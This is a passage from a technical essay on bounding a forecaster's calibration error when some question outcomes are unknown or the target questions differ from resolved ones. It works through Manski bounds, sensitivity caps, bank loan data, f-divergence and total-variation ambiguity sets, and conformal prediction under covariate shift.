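For forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the largest possible gaps are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.74, so the identified set for the calibration error runs from 0 to 0.74. The error is 0.74 only if every question forecast below one half resolves yes, every question forecast above one half resolves no, and those at 0.5 all resolve the same way. Moving the frequencies gradually from these extremes to the forecasts produces every smaller error, so the bound is sharp.

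Because s and 1 − s add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so the upper end is at least 0.5 for any forecaster and any mix of questions. Without answers or assumptions, nobody can show that a forecaster's calibration error is below 0.5, which is about 20 times the 0.024 measured on the resolved questions.

The upper end is also a poor guide to which forecaster to trust. The range is 0 to 0.5 for a forecaster that always states 0.5, and 0 to 1 for one that states only 0 or 1. The forecaster in the running example could reduce its worst case from 0.74 to 0.5 by replacing every forecast with 0.5, but that would discard all the information in its forecasts.

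The expected Brier score at forecast s is s² if every question resolves no and (1 − s)² if every question resolves yes. On the target questions, the expected score lies between 0.09 and 0.57. The lower end is above zero because a forecast of 0.3 or 0.5 gets a positive score however the question resolves.

It may be possible to compare two forecasters usefully even when the range of possible calibration errors is wide for each. Suppose one gives a set of unanswered questions a probability of 0.9 and the other gives the same questions 0.8. Their calibration errors lie between 0 and 0.9 and between 0 and 0.8, respectively. Because both forecasters face the same answers, their errors differ by at most 0.1 at any single frequency of yes. Subtracting one range from the other ignores this, and would allow the first error to exceed the second by as much as 0.9 or fall short of it by as much as 0.8.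 Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply the same principle when they judge whether an algorithm is on the frontier between fairness and accuracy. They use the same distribution of missing outcomes for the algorithm and all its rivals. In some cases, they can then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

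### Pools in which some questions have resolved

Now suppose the analyst wants the calibration error of a mixed pool, in which half the questions at each forecast have resolved. Let r be the frequency of yes among the resolved half. If every unresolved question resolves no, the frequency in the whole pool is r/2. If every one resolves yes, it is r/2 + 1/2. The frequencies from the running example give these ranges:

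| Forecast s | Frequency among resolved, r | Frequency in the whole pool | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.060 to 0.560 | 0.460 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.165 to 0.665 | 0.365 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 to 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.330 to 0.830 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.435 to 0.935 | 0.465 |

Every range contains its forecast, so the smallest possible ECE is 0. The largest is the average of the last column, (0.460 + 0.365 + 0.250 + 0.370 + 0.465) / 5 = 0.382. Knowing half the answers has roughly halved the range of possible ECEs.

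No set of answers produces an ECE above 0.382, but it is easy to derive a looser bound. The ECE is 0.024 among the resolved questions, and the missing half can move each frequency by at most 0.5, so the ECE is at most 0.524. This bound is valid but not sharp. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls such a bound an outer bound. Outer bounds commonly arise when someone bounds the parts of a quantity separately and adds the results as if the worst cases could all occur together.

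The improvement from 0.74 to 0.382 also applies only to the pool. The resolved half has a known error of 0.024, and the error of the unresolved half can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.74. Mixing in resolved questions makes the reported range much narrower but gives an analyst no more information about the unresolved ones. Dividing the pool by subject or horizon doesn't help either, because the worst cases for the parts add up to the same worst case for the whole.

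When few answers are missing, the range of possible ECE can exclude zero. If 10% of the questions at each forecast are unresolved, the ECE of the pool lies between 0.006 and 0.096. At forecast 0.9, the frequency of yes is at most 0.883 even if every unresolved question resolves yes, so the forecaster is certainly overconfident there. This holds until about 23% of the answers are missing. Beyond that, the resolved answers are compatible with perfect calibration at all five forecasts.

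All of this assumes that the recorded answers are right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) considers a single annotator who answers every question but makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The calibration error is then generally not point identified, even though no answer is missing. The paper constructs two worlds in which the forecasts and the annotator's answers have the same distribution, but the calibration error is 1/8 in one and 5/32 in the other.

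### Stronger conclusions and weaker credibility

At the other extreme, an analyst can assume that the answers are missing at random, which shrinks the range to a point if overlap also holds. The conclusion becomes less believable as the analyst assumes more, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The law doesn't measure credibility, and two analysts may reasonably disagree about how believable an assumption is. But they must agree on the range that needs no assumption, so Manski recommends starting there and examining how much each added assumption narrows it.

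He also distinguishes assumptions that the data could refute from those they could not. An assumption about the missing outcomes themselves, such as missing at random, can never be refuted because no observation bears on it. Data can sometimes refute an assumption about the whole population, such as perfect calibration across the pool. The record above refutes perfect calibration if 10% of the answers are missing, but not if half are.

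Between the two extremes is what Manski calls a "vast middle ground". One approach there is to find a variable that affects whether an outcome becomes known but is unrelated to the outcome itself. In Manski's example, three clinicians have similar patients. Using each clinician's records separately, without assumptions, an analyst bounds the survival probability between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.6, a result that the second and third ranges give without the first, even though the first is the narrowest.

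Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the same idea for decisions such as bail, where strict and lenient judges release different shares of similar defendants. They derive tight bounds on a classifier's error from the differences between judges. They also give a condition that point identifies the error, but consider it overly strong. A forecasting platform could produce the same kind of evidence by randomly choosing which hard-to-check questions its staff investigate. This helps only with questions that somebody could resolve now with more effort, which excludes questions about the next century.

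### A cap on the difference between resolved and unresolved questions

A simpler assumption limits how different the missing answers may be from the known ones. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy develop this approach in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) for algorithms that predict loan defaults, crimes by released defendants and medical conditions. In each case, an earlier decision determines which outcomes become known. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it offers a loan and the applicant accepts it. Applicants who take the loan may differ from the others in ways that don't appear in the bank's records, for instance because the others found a better offer elsewhere.

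Translated to forecasting questions, their central quantity is

δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | unresolved, x) − P(Y = 1 | resolved, x)

This is the difference between the two frequencies of yes among questions with the same recorded features x. Let μ₁(x) be the frequency among the resolved questions and π₀(x) the share that are unresolved. The outcome probability for all questions with features x is then

η(x) = μ₁(x) + π₀(x) δ(x)

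Only δ(x) is unknown. The analyst chooses lower and upper limits for it, which may vary with x. Setting both limits to zero is the missing-at-random assumption. Letting δ(x) run from −μ₁(x) to 1 − μ₁(x) allows every possible frequency and reproduces Manski's bounds. Limits between these two cases give an intermediate range.

Other models, such as the odds-ratio model in the later section on safety decisions, instead limit how strongly hidden factors influence which outcomes become known. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit the outcomes directly because it is hard to reason about why past judges, doctors or loan applicants decided as they did. The argument carries over to forecasting, where a question may remain unresolved because of how its author worded it, what an agency chose to record, or how far away the date is. They also show that several of the other models imply limits on the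 outcomes, so the choice is partly a matter of convenience.

Suppose the analyst in the mixed pool records nothing about a question except its forecast. Then x is s, the reference frequency μ₁(x) is the r in the table above, and a cap d means that the unresolved frequency is within d of r. The error changes as follows:

| Cap d on the difference | ECE of the unresolved half | ECE of the whole pool |
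|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.074 | 0.005 to 0.049 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.124 | 0 to 0.074 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.224 | 0 to 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.524 | 0 to 0.274 |
| no cap | 0 to 0.740 | 0 to 0.382 |

For caps up to 0.5, the upper end for the unresolved half is 0.024 + d, because in the worst case each frequency moves further from its forecast in the direction it is already off. The assumed cap therefore accounts for nearly all of the upper end, and the resolved questions contribute only the reference values and the 0.024.

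Knowing the sign of the difference tightens the lower bound too. If unresolved questions resolve yes less often than resolved ones, but by no more than 0.1, the ECE of the unresolved half lies between 0.014 and 0.104. The forecaster is already overconfident at 0.7 and 0.9, and a lower frequency of yes can only widen those two gaps.

The limits can also be proportional to the observed frequency. Rambachan and colleagues use such limits for their own data, assuming that unselected cases have an outcome probability between Γ_low and Γ_high times that of selected cases with the same features. This suits rare events such as defaults, for which an absolute cap of 0.1 would allow a 2% risk to rise to 12%. It suits forecasting questions less well, because the bounds depend on which answer the wording counts as yes. With factors of 1/1.5 and 1.5, the frequency at forecast 0.9 can fall from 0.87 to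 0.58. If the questions had been worded to ask whether each event would fail to happen, the frequency of yes would be 0.13 and could rise only to 0.195, which corresponds to a fall from 0.87 to 0.805 in the original wording.

A proxy, meaning a related outcome that the analyst observes for every case, can also limit the true frequency. For example, a default on a credit card can stand in for a default on a mortgage. Suppose the proxy agrees with the true outcome as often among unselected cases as among selected ones. If the two agree 90% of the time and the proxy is positive for 5% of the unselected cases, the true frequency among those cases lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The width of the range here is twice the share of positive proxies, so a rare proxy gives a narrow range. The assumption of equal agreement cannot be tested, because the true outcome is missing for the unselected cases.

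### Why the bounds are simple to compute

The outcome enters the mean squared error linearly. Y is either 0 or 1, so Y² = Y, and

(s − Y)² = s² + (1 − 2s) Y

Taking averages replaces Y with η(x), which is itself linear in δ(x). The worst case therefore puts each δ(x) at one of its two limits, the upper where s is below one half and the lower where s is above it, so no search over combinations is needed. The frequency of yes within a bin of forecasts is also linear in δ(x), because it is an average of Y over the questions in that bin. It is largest when every δ(x) in the bin is at its upper limit and smallest when every one is at its lower limit.

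Rambachan and colleagues measure calibration by the frequency in each bin. Bounding the ECE takes one more step because it uses absolute values. At each forecast s, the largest possible gap is the distance from s to the farther end of the range for the frequency. The smallest is zero if the range contains s, and otherwise the distance from s to the nearer end. Averaging the largest gaps over forecasts gives the upper bound on the ECE, and averaging the smallest gives the lower bound. In the worst case, all the questions that share a forecast deviate in the same direction, since deviations in opposite directions would cancel.

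Some other measures are harder to bound, such as the true positive rate, the share of actual yes cases that a rule flags. Its denominator, the number of yes cases, is unknown. Changing one missing outcome alters the weight of all the others, so the analyst has to solve an optimisation problem to find the bounds.

In practice, μ₁(x) and π₀(x) are estimates. Rambachan and colleagues correct the bounds so that errors in these estimates matter mainly through the product of the two errors, which lets analysts use flexible machine-learning methods for both. In simulations with 1,000 or more cases, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true bounds about 95% of the time. With more data, these intervals shrink to the range between the lower and upper bounds, but no further.

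### Loan applications at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues apply the method to 372,346 personal loan applications that Commonwealth Bank of Australia received between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was 10,000 Australian dollars. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. For the other two-thirds, nobody knows whether the applicant would have defaulted.

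They trained a benchmark credit score on the funded applications in one part of the data and evaluated it on the other part. Its mean squared error among funded applications was 0.143. They then assumed that unfunded applicants were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded features. At Γ = 1, the lower and upper bounds on the error are both 0.143. At Γ = 2, they are 0.138 and 0.182. Most of this range lies above 0.143 because extra defaults increase the error wherever the score is below one half, which evidently covers most of the applications.

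The mean squared error of 0.143 is surprisingly large for such a rare event. Always forecasting 2% would give an error of about 0.02 among funded applications. Scatter of the answers around the calibration curve can account for no more than that 0.02, so by the decomposition of the Brier score, at least 0.12 of the 0.143 is squared calibration error. This corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.35 between score and default rate. Unless the evaluation data contained more defaults than the full set of loans, the score was at best useful for ranking applicants, and its values were far from probabilities of default. The bounds remain valid, but most of the error they describe is present among the funded applications, before accounting for missing outcomes.

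How well the score ranked applicants was also uncertain. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.637 if the unfunded applicants were like the funded ones. At Γ = 1.5, it could be from 0.575 to 0.705.

Assumptions about the missing outcomes would also change who gets a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a second score by assuming that unfunded applicants may be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank funded only the third of applications with the lowest predicted risk, switching from the benchmark to this score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

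### Breakdown values

An analyst who can't defend any particular cap can instead report the breakdown value, the weakest assumption that still supports a given conclusion. In the bank's data, the benchmark score had a mean squared error of 0.169 for applications with below-median income and 0.136 for those above, a difference of about 24%. Rambachan and colleagues asked how different the unfunded applicants would have to be before this disparity could disappear. The ranges of possible error for the two groups begin to overlap at Γ = 1.69, so if unfunded applicants are less than 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones, the score is less accurate for the poorer group. The area under the ROC curve hardly differed between the groups (0.616 for the poorer and 0.603 for the richer).

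A conclusion can still be true at its breakdown value. At Γ = 1.69 the disparity disappears only if the missing defaults fall in the least favourable way in both groups, raising the error for richer applicants and lowering it for poorer ones. If the hidden differences worked similarly in both groups, the disparity might well remain at a much larger Γ.

In the running example, suppose a decision requires an ECE of at most 0.1. For the unresolved half, 0.024 + d must not exceed 0.1, so the breakdown value is d = 0.076. For the whole pool it is 0.152, because only the answers in the unresolved half can differ. The conclusion that the forecaster is not perfectly calibrated on the unresolved half has a breakdown value of 0.04, the largest gap in the resolved record.

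Whether 0.076 is a comfortable margin depends on how much unresolved questions are likely to differ from resolved ones. In the earlier example with a forecast of 0.7, year-ahead questions resolved yes 20 percentage points less often than month-ahead ones. If horizon is not among the recorded features, and the unresolved questions look further ahead than the resolved ones, a difference of 0.2 would not be surprising and the conclusion would fail. Recording the horizon removes that particular difference from δ(x), but it also shows which horizons have no resolved questions.

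### Where no similar question has resolved

Rambachan and colleagues assume strict overlap, which means that for every x, the probability that the outcome becomes known is at least some fixed positive number. Without this condition, μ₁(x) does not exist for some x. The difference δ(x) is then undefined there, so a cap of 0.1 on it has no meaning.

Manski (1992) distinguishes the selection problem, where outcomes are missing for some cases but observed for their counterparts, from extrapolation, which is predicting outcomes for cases unlike any observed. Assuming only that η(x) is continuous doesn't help with extrapolation, because continuity doesn't determine how far from the data one can go before the outcome probability changes by 0.1. The later section on smoothness quantifies that rate of change.

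Manski's own bounds need no overlap because they don't use the resolved frequency at the same x. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) relies on this to evaluate alternative ways of assigning reviewers to papers. Some pairings that a new policy would make had no chance of occurring under the old one, so the paper inserts the lowest and then the highest score that the review questionnaire allows for them.

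The same combination works for the set of target questions in which 20% look a month ahead, 50% a year and 30% a century. At a forecast of 0.7, if month-ahead and year-ahead questions resolve yes as often as they did before, they contribute 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.39 to the frequency of yes. The century-ahead questions add anything from 0 to 0.3, so the frequency lies between 0.39 and 0.69, and its gap from the forecast between 0.01 and 0.31. The reweighted estimate of the frequency, 0.557, is within these bounds, but it relies on the assumption that century-ahead questions resolve yes as often as the others do on average.

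To get a narrower range, an analyst has to borrow a reference frequency from resolved questions and limit how far the century-ahead frequency can differ from it. With a limit of 0.2, the gap at forecast 0.7 lies between 0.10 and 0.22 if the analyst borrows the year-ahead frequency of 0.5, and between 0.04 and 0.16 if the analyst borrows the month-ahead frequency of 0.7. Year-ahead questions seem the more natural choice because their horizon is closer to a century, but it is still 99 years short, and the limit has to cover that distance as well as any hidden differences.

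In the running example, an analyst can again restore overlap by using the forecast as the only feature. The upper end is again 0.024 + d, but d must cover every difference between a century-ahead question and a month-ahead one with the same forecast. An analyst who caps d at 0.1 assumes that the frequencies in the resolved record hold to within ten percentage points a century ahead, which is false in world B.

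## Worst cases over f-divergence ambiguity sets

A cap on δ(x) limits the answers to one kind of question at a time. An analyst can instead limit the distance between two whole distributions: P, the distribution of question-answer pairs among the resolved questions, and Q, the distribution of such pairs among the target questions. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen distance, the radius, of P. The bound on the calibration error is the largest error under any distribution in the set. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) uses such sets for a related problem, the probability of insurance losses beyond the range of the data.

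The result depends on how the analyst measures distance between distributions. The f-divergences compare how probable the same pair is under the two distributions and ignore how similar different pairs are. (Wasserstein distances, covered in a later section, take similarity into account.) An f-divergence therefore treats two questions whose dates differ by a day as no more alike than a question about next year and one about the next century.

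### Density ratios and probability outside the support

Write z for a question-answer pair, p(z) for its probability among the resolved questions and q(z) for its probability among the target questions. An f-divergence has the form

D(Q‖P) = Σ p(z) φ(q(z)/p(z)) + φ∞ · Q₀

The sum runs over the pairs with p(z) > 0 and becomes an integral when the features are continuous. The "f" in "f-divergence" is written φ here because f already stands for the forecaster. The function φ is convex with φ(1) = 0, so two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Q₀ is the share of target pairs with p(z) = 0.

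The number φ∞ is the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. As p(z) shrinks towards zero with q(z) fixed, the contribution p(z)φ(q(z)/p(z)) tends to q(z)φ∞, because it equals q(z) times φ(t)/t at t = q(z)/p(z). In the last term, each unit of probability that the target places where the resolved questions have none therefore adds φ∞ to the divergence. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) tabulates φ∞ for the common divergences, and its value differs sharply between them.

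The table applies five divergences to the earlier set of target questions with forecast 0.7, of which 20% are month-ahead, 50% year-ahead and 30% century-ahead. Among the resolved questions, the shares are 80%, 20% and zero. Month-ahead questions resolve yes at the same rate in both sets, and so do year-ahead questions.

| Divergence | φ(t) | φ∞ | Value in the example | Value if the supports are disjoint |
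|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | t log t − t + 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Pearson chi-squared | (t − 1)² | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| KL with P and Q exchanged | −log t + t − 1 | 1 | 0.93 | infinite |
| Total variation | half the distance of t from 1 | 1/2 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)²/2 | 1/2 | 0.28 | 1 |

KL and chi-squared would be infinite even if only one target question in a million was about events a century ahead. Total variation and Hellinger never exceed 1, and they equal 1 exactly when the two supports don't overlap.

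### What a finite KL or chi-squared ball leaves out

Because φ∞ is infinite for KL and chi-squared, every distribution at a finite divergence from P puts all its probability on the support of P. If P contains only month-ahead and year-ahead questions, raising the radius from 0.1 to 10 admits more extreme mixtures of them, and stranger answers to them, but no century-ahead questions. The worst case over the set is sharp, but it doesn't bound the calibration error on the target questions, because their distribution isn't in the set.

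The KL case has a convenient formula. For any bounded quantity g that depends on the question and its answer, the largest average of g over all distributions Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ r is

max E_Q[g] = min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log E_P[exp(g/λ)] }

One direction of the formula follows from a classical result of Donsker and Varadhan, which the review states and proves. It implies that E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(h)] for every bounded h. Setting h = g/λ and multiplying by λ shows that E_Q[g] is at most the formula's right-hand side for every Q in the set and every λ. The two sides are equal at the best λ, where the worst-case Q multiplies each pair's probability under P by a factor proportional to exp(g/λ). The formula replaces a search over all distributions with a search over λ alone, and it uses only averages over the resolved questions.

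Suppose g is 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, and the event has probability 0.01 under P. Then E_P[exp(g/λ)] is 0.99 + 0.01 exp(1/λ). With a radius of 0.1, the minimum is at λ ≈ 0.46, and the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives the event is about 0.08. If the event has never occurred among the resolved questions, and P gives it probability zero, the logarithm is log 1 = 0 and only λr remains. This falls to zero as λ shrinks, so the bound on the event's probability is zero at every radius.

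The worst case drops abruptly when the starting probability reaches zero. At radius 0.1, the worst-case probability is about 0.08 for an event with starting probability 0.01, 0.023 for one in ten thousand, and 0.012 for one in a million, but an event with starting probability zero stays at zero. No realistic number of resolved questions can distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero, yet the bound depends almost entirely on which of the two the analyst enters.

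Chi-squared sets behave the same way. By another formula in the review, the average of g can change by at most √(r × the variance of g under P). For the event with probability 0.01 and a radius of 0.1, the probability can rise to at most 0.01 + √(0.1 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.041. An event with probability zero under P has zero variance, so its bound is again zero.

An analyst can avoid the zeros by centring the set on a fitted model that gives some probability to events nobody has seen. Insurers do this when they fit a curve to past fire losses and extend it to larger ones. The bound is then positive, but it depends on the model's guess about those events. Birghila and colleagues prove that the worst-case probability of an extreme loss is more sensitive to the reference model's tail under an f-divergence than under a Wasserstein distance, where the rate at which that probability falls depends only on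 the set and not on the reference model's tail. For century-ahead questions, the fitted model would have to supply both their share and how often they resolve yes, and the disagreement between the three log-odds models in the earlier example shows how widely such estimates can differ.

Exchanging P and Q in the divergence is another way to admit new questions. In a chi-squared set of radius r with the reference distribution in first place, a point outside the support can receive up to 1 − 1/(1 + r) of the probability, a formula that appears in *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (2019). At radius 0.1 that is about 9%. If the other questions keep their proportions, the radius must be at least 0.43 to admit a target in which 30% of the questions concern events a century away. The set doesn't restrict the answers to those questions, so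 they contribute their share times the no-assumption range to the bound. The method still fails when all the target questions lie outside the support, because the exchanged divergences are infinite there too.

### Total variation and the calibration error

Total variation has a plain meaning: it is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Equivalently, it is the share of probability that one must move to turn P into Q. It leads to a simple bound on the calibration error, which starts from another way of writing the ECE:

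ECE = max over v of E[v(s)(Y − s)], where v(s) may take any value from −1 to 1

At a given forecast s, the average of Y − s is c(s) − s. The best v is +1 where c(s) > s and −1 where c(s) < s, so each forecast contributes |c(s) − s|. The average of these contributions is the ECE.

Now fix any v. The quantity v(s)(Y − s) always lies between −1 and 1, so moving a share ε of the probability from one place to another changes its average by at most 2ε. This holds for every v, and therefore for the maximum:

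ECE_Q ≤ ECE_P + 2 TV(P, Q)

In the running example, a total variation radius of 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.024 + 0.10 = 0.124. An analyst with a KL radius can use the same bound because total variation is at most √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. A KL radius of 0.005 therefore also gives 0.124.

*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves a bound of the same form for the calibration distance, the smallest average change in the forecasts that would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. The calibration distance changes by at most five times the total variation. The lemma behind this result gives the same factor of five for the ECE, so the argument above gives a tighter constant for that measure.

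Even the factor of two is unnecessary here, because the analyst can see the target forecasts and knows that a fifth of them fall at each of the five values. With the mix of forecasts fixed, probability can move only between yes and no at the same forecast. Each such move changes Y − s by exactly 1, so the bound becomes 0.024 + 0.05 = 0.074, which is sharp. A cap of d = 0.05 gave the same figure for the unresolved half of the mixed pool, because when the forecast mix is the same, the total variation between the two sets of forecast-answer pairs is the average distance between c_Q(s) and c(s). A total variation radius therefore caps the average difference, whereas d capped the difference at each forecast.

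That identity gives a distance of 0.024 in world A, where every target frequency equals its forecast, and 0.192 in world B, where none of the institutions survives. An analyst who chooses a radius of 0.05 therefore assumes that world B is false.

The distances for the two worlds are small only because they compare forecasts and answers and leave out the questions. Measured on complete question-answer pairs, each world is at the maximum distance of 1, because no target question has a resolved counterpart. The bound is then 0.024 + 2 = 2.024 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The general bound, 0.024 + 2r, stops being useful much earlier, at r = 0.358, where it passes the running example's no-assumption limit of 0.74. Using the squared Hellinger distance h doesn't help, because it only guarantees that total variation is at most √(h(2 − h)), which equals 1 when the supports are disjoint and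 h = 1.

Dropping the questions' features makes the KL divergence finite as well. In world B, it is about 0.41 between the two sets of forecast-answer pairs. Nearly all of that comes from the questions forecast at 0.9, where the frequency of no is 0.13 among resolved questions and 1 among target questions. So an f-divergence set can contain a target with no resolved counterpart if the analyst describes questions only by their forecasts. The radius then has to cover as much as the cap d did.

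Some researchers use ambiguity sets to train a predictor, rather than evaluate one, so that it performs well under every distribution in the set. This doesn't produce a calibrated forecaster. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) shows that even the predictor with the lowest possible worst-case loss can have very uneven calibration errors across the set. Suppose an event has probability 0.5 under one distribution in the set and 0.9 under another. Under the Brier score, the forecast with the best worst case is 0.5, which scores 0.25 under both distributions, because any other forecast scores worse than 0.25 under the first. The 0.5 forecast is perfectly calibrated under the first distribution but has a calibration gap of 0.4 under the second.

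### The price of shift

Chi-squared divergence also measures how many resolved questions an analyst needs when overlap is thin. Pournaderi (2026) proves this for conformal prediction in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to build ranges meant to contain the true answer a chosen share of the time, say 90%. Under covariate shift, it weights past cases by the ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), as in the reweighting of calibration curves. Pournaderi assumes that this ratio exists and is known, so the target must lie inside the support of the past cases.

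The theorem, which Pournaderi calls the price of shift, has two halves. If the weights are bounded, then with high probability the share of ranges that contain the answer misses its target by at most an amount that scales, up to a logarithm, as

√((1 + χ²)/m)

Here m is the number of past cases, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two mixes of questions, which equals the average of w(x)² over the past cases, minus 1. Conversely, for any value of χ² there is a problem with only two kinds of case on which no rule for setting the width of the ranges, however it uses the past answers, beats this rate once m is large enough. In effect, m cases drawn from the wrong mix are worth m/(1 + χ²) cases from the right one.

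The earlier reweighting example, with 1,000 resolved questions at forecast 0.7, shows the same effect. Month-ahead questions made up 80% of the resolved questions and 20% of the target questions, and year-ahead questions made up the rest. The divergence is 0.2²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2 − 1 = 2.25, so the 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 308. With 308 answers, a frequency of 0.54 has a standard error of 0.028, the same as for the reweighted estimate. The next table keeps the target mix and reduces the number of year-ahead questions among the 1,000.

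| Year-ahead questions among 1,000 resolved | χ² | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.25 | 308 |
| 20 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 319 | 3 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 |

Having more resolved questions of both kinds makes up for thin overlap. The last row has no overlap, so the theorem does not apply.

The theorem is much more informative about how the error scales than about how large it is. For 90% ranges with 1,000 cases, χ² = 2.25 and a largest weight of 4, the upper bound holds the error to at most 0.61 with 95% probability, which guarantees very little. The lower bound shows that the error is at least 0.0015 on the problem constructed for it. Pournaderi chose the simplest statements that show the rate and points to sharper versions elsewhere.

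Conformal prediction shows clearly when overlap runs out, because its range then includes every possible value. A 90% range does so whenever the new case holds more than 10% of the total weight. In the table's third row, the two past year-ahead questions weigh 400 each and the 998 month-ahead questions weigh 200 together. A new year-ahead question adds another 400, which is 29% of the 1,400 total, so its 90% range includes both yes and no. In Pournaderi's simulation with 500 past cases and a χ² of about 500, the range included every possible value for 38% of new cases.

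An ordinary shift can produce a divergence of 500. If a normally distributed feature shifts by μ standard deviations, χ² is exp(μ²) − 1, which is about 517 at μ = 2.5. Small shifts in many independent features also compound, so ten features with a χ² of 1 each have a joint χ² of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. Describing the questions more fully therefore makes the resolved ones less useful for bounding calibration error.

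Pournaderi proposes discarding features before weighting. This never increases χ², and it does no harm if the discarded features have no bearing on the answer. In the same simulation, reducing the features to a single number cut the share of infinite ranges from 38% to 8%, and the ranges still contained the answer 92% of the time. But, as with shared representations, discarding features that do matter turns a shift in the features into a shift in the answers given the remaining features. Pournaderi's example merges two kinds of case, with average outcomes of 0 and 3. The past cases are split equally between the two kinds, while the target cases are all of the first. Merging lowers χ² from 1 to 0, but the outcome distributions of the past and target cases still differ by 0.43 in total variation, and no reweighting of the merged data can remove that difference.

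### Where the radius comes from

Much of the theory of ambiguity sets uses the radius to cover sampling error. The analyst has N draws from a distribution and wants a set large enough to contain that distribution with, say, 95% probability. The necessary radius shrinks as N grows. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports that for KL with P and Q exchanged, a radius proportional to 1/N gives the least conservative confidence bound in large samples. Such a radius does not account for differences between resolved and target questions, which remain however large N becomes.

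A radius for the shift itself needs some other justification. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, which presents a method for flagging machine-written text. The method guarantees a false-alarm rate on documents like those used to calibrate it. On other documents, the guarantee worsens by at most the total variation distance between the two groups. They point out that a small sample from the new setting doesn't establish this distance. When the target questions have no answers, a sample of any size can reveal only the shift in the questions and forecasts.

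It would help if the visible shift in the features predicted the hidden shift in the answers. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) tests this on the Pipeline project and ManyLabs 1, two projects in which many research groups ran the same psychology experiments. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each hypothesis, the analysis uses full data from a source site to try to predict the effect found at a target site, whose outcomes are hidden.

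Reweighting the source participants to resemble the target ones did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target. In both projects, nominal 95% prediction intervals that assume covariate shift contained the target's estimate less than 95% of the time. The sites therefore differed in something other than the participants' recorded traits.

*Beyond Reweighting* then compares two standardised measures:

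- The covariate shift is the root mean square, over the recorded features, of the difference in means between the sites, each divided by the feature's standard deviation. Two features that differ by 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations give √((0.09 + 0.16)/2) ≈ 0.35.
- The conditional shift is the difference in effect that remains after reweighting, divided by the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the features don't explain.

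For most pairs of sites, the ratio of the conditional shift to the covariate shift was at most 1, so the observable covariate shift can be used to set a radius for the unobserved conditional shift. A simple version of this rule sets the limit at 0.75 times the usual normal multiplier, or 1.47 covariate-shift units in either direction for a 95% interval. Intervals based on this pattern came close to their nominal coverage. Worst-case intervals over a KL ball were much wider, even though their radius was calculated from the full data, including target outcomes that a real forecaster would not have.

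The proposed explanation is a model in which minor differences in recruitment or procedure randomly and independently raise or lower the probability of many small groups of people. These changes favour no direction, so they shift the outcome about as much as they shift the features, or less. A KL ball also guards against shifts that concentrate all of the allowed change where it does the most harm, so it is needlessly wide if shifts are random.

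This work assumes overlap, so its method covers only targets inside the support of the source. In one set of runs, the analysis dropped any feature whose average at the target site lay outside the range seen at the source. The sites all ran the same experiment on people, and no one tried to make the populations differ. Unresolved forecasting questions differ systematically from resolved ones because of their horizon, so the argument from haphazard disturbances doesn't apply to them.

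Applying the rule anyway gives wide limits. At forecast 0.7, the reweighting example moves the share of year-ahead questions from 20% to 80%, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. The variation in answers that horizon doesn't explain has a standard deviation of about 0.47. A ratio of 1 therefore allows the reweighted frequency of 0.54 to be off by 0.70, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, even though both kinds of question have resolved. At the same ratio, a cap of 0.05 would require the features to differ by at most about 0.11 standard deviations.

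Century-ahead questions have no reweighted frequency to start from, but their covariate shift can still be computed. In that example, a century lies about 6.6 standard deviations beyond the average resolved horizon on a logarithmic scale, and a shift that large allows any frequency. However, the measure averages over features. If the analyst also records 99 features that have the same average in both sets, the measure falls from 6.6 to 0.66 and the allowed shift falls to 0.31, even though the questions are just as far in the future.

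## Bounds from smoothness

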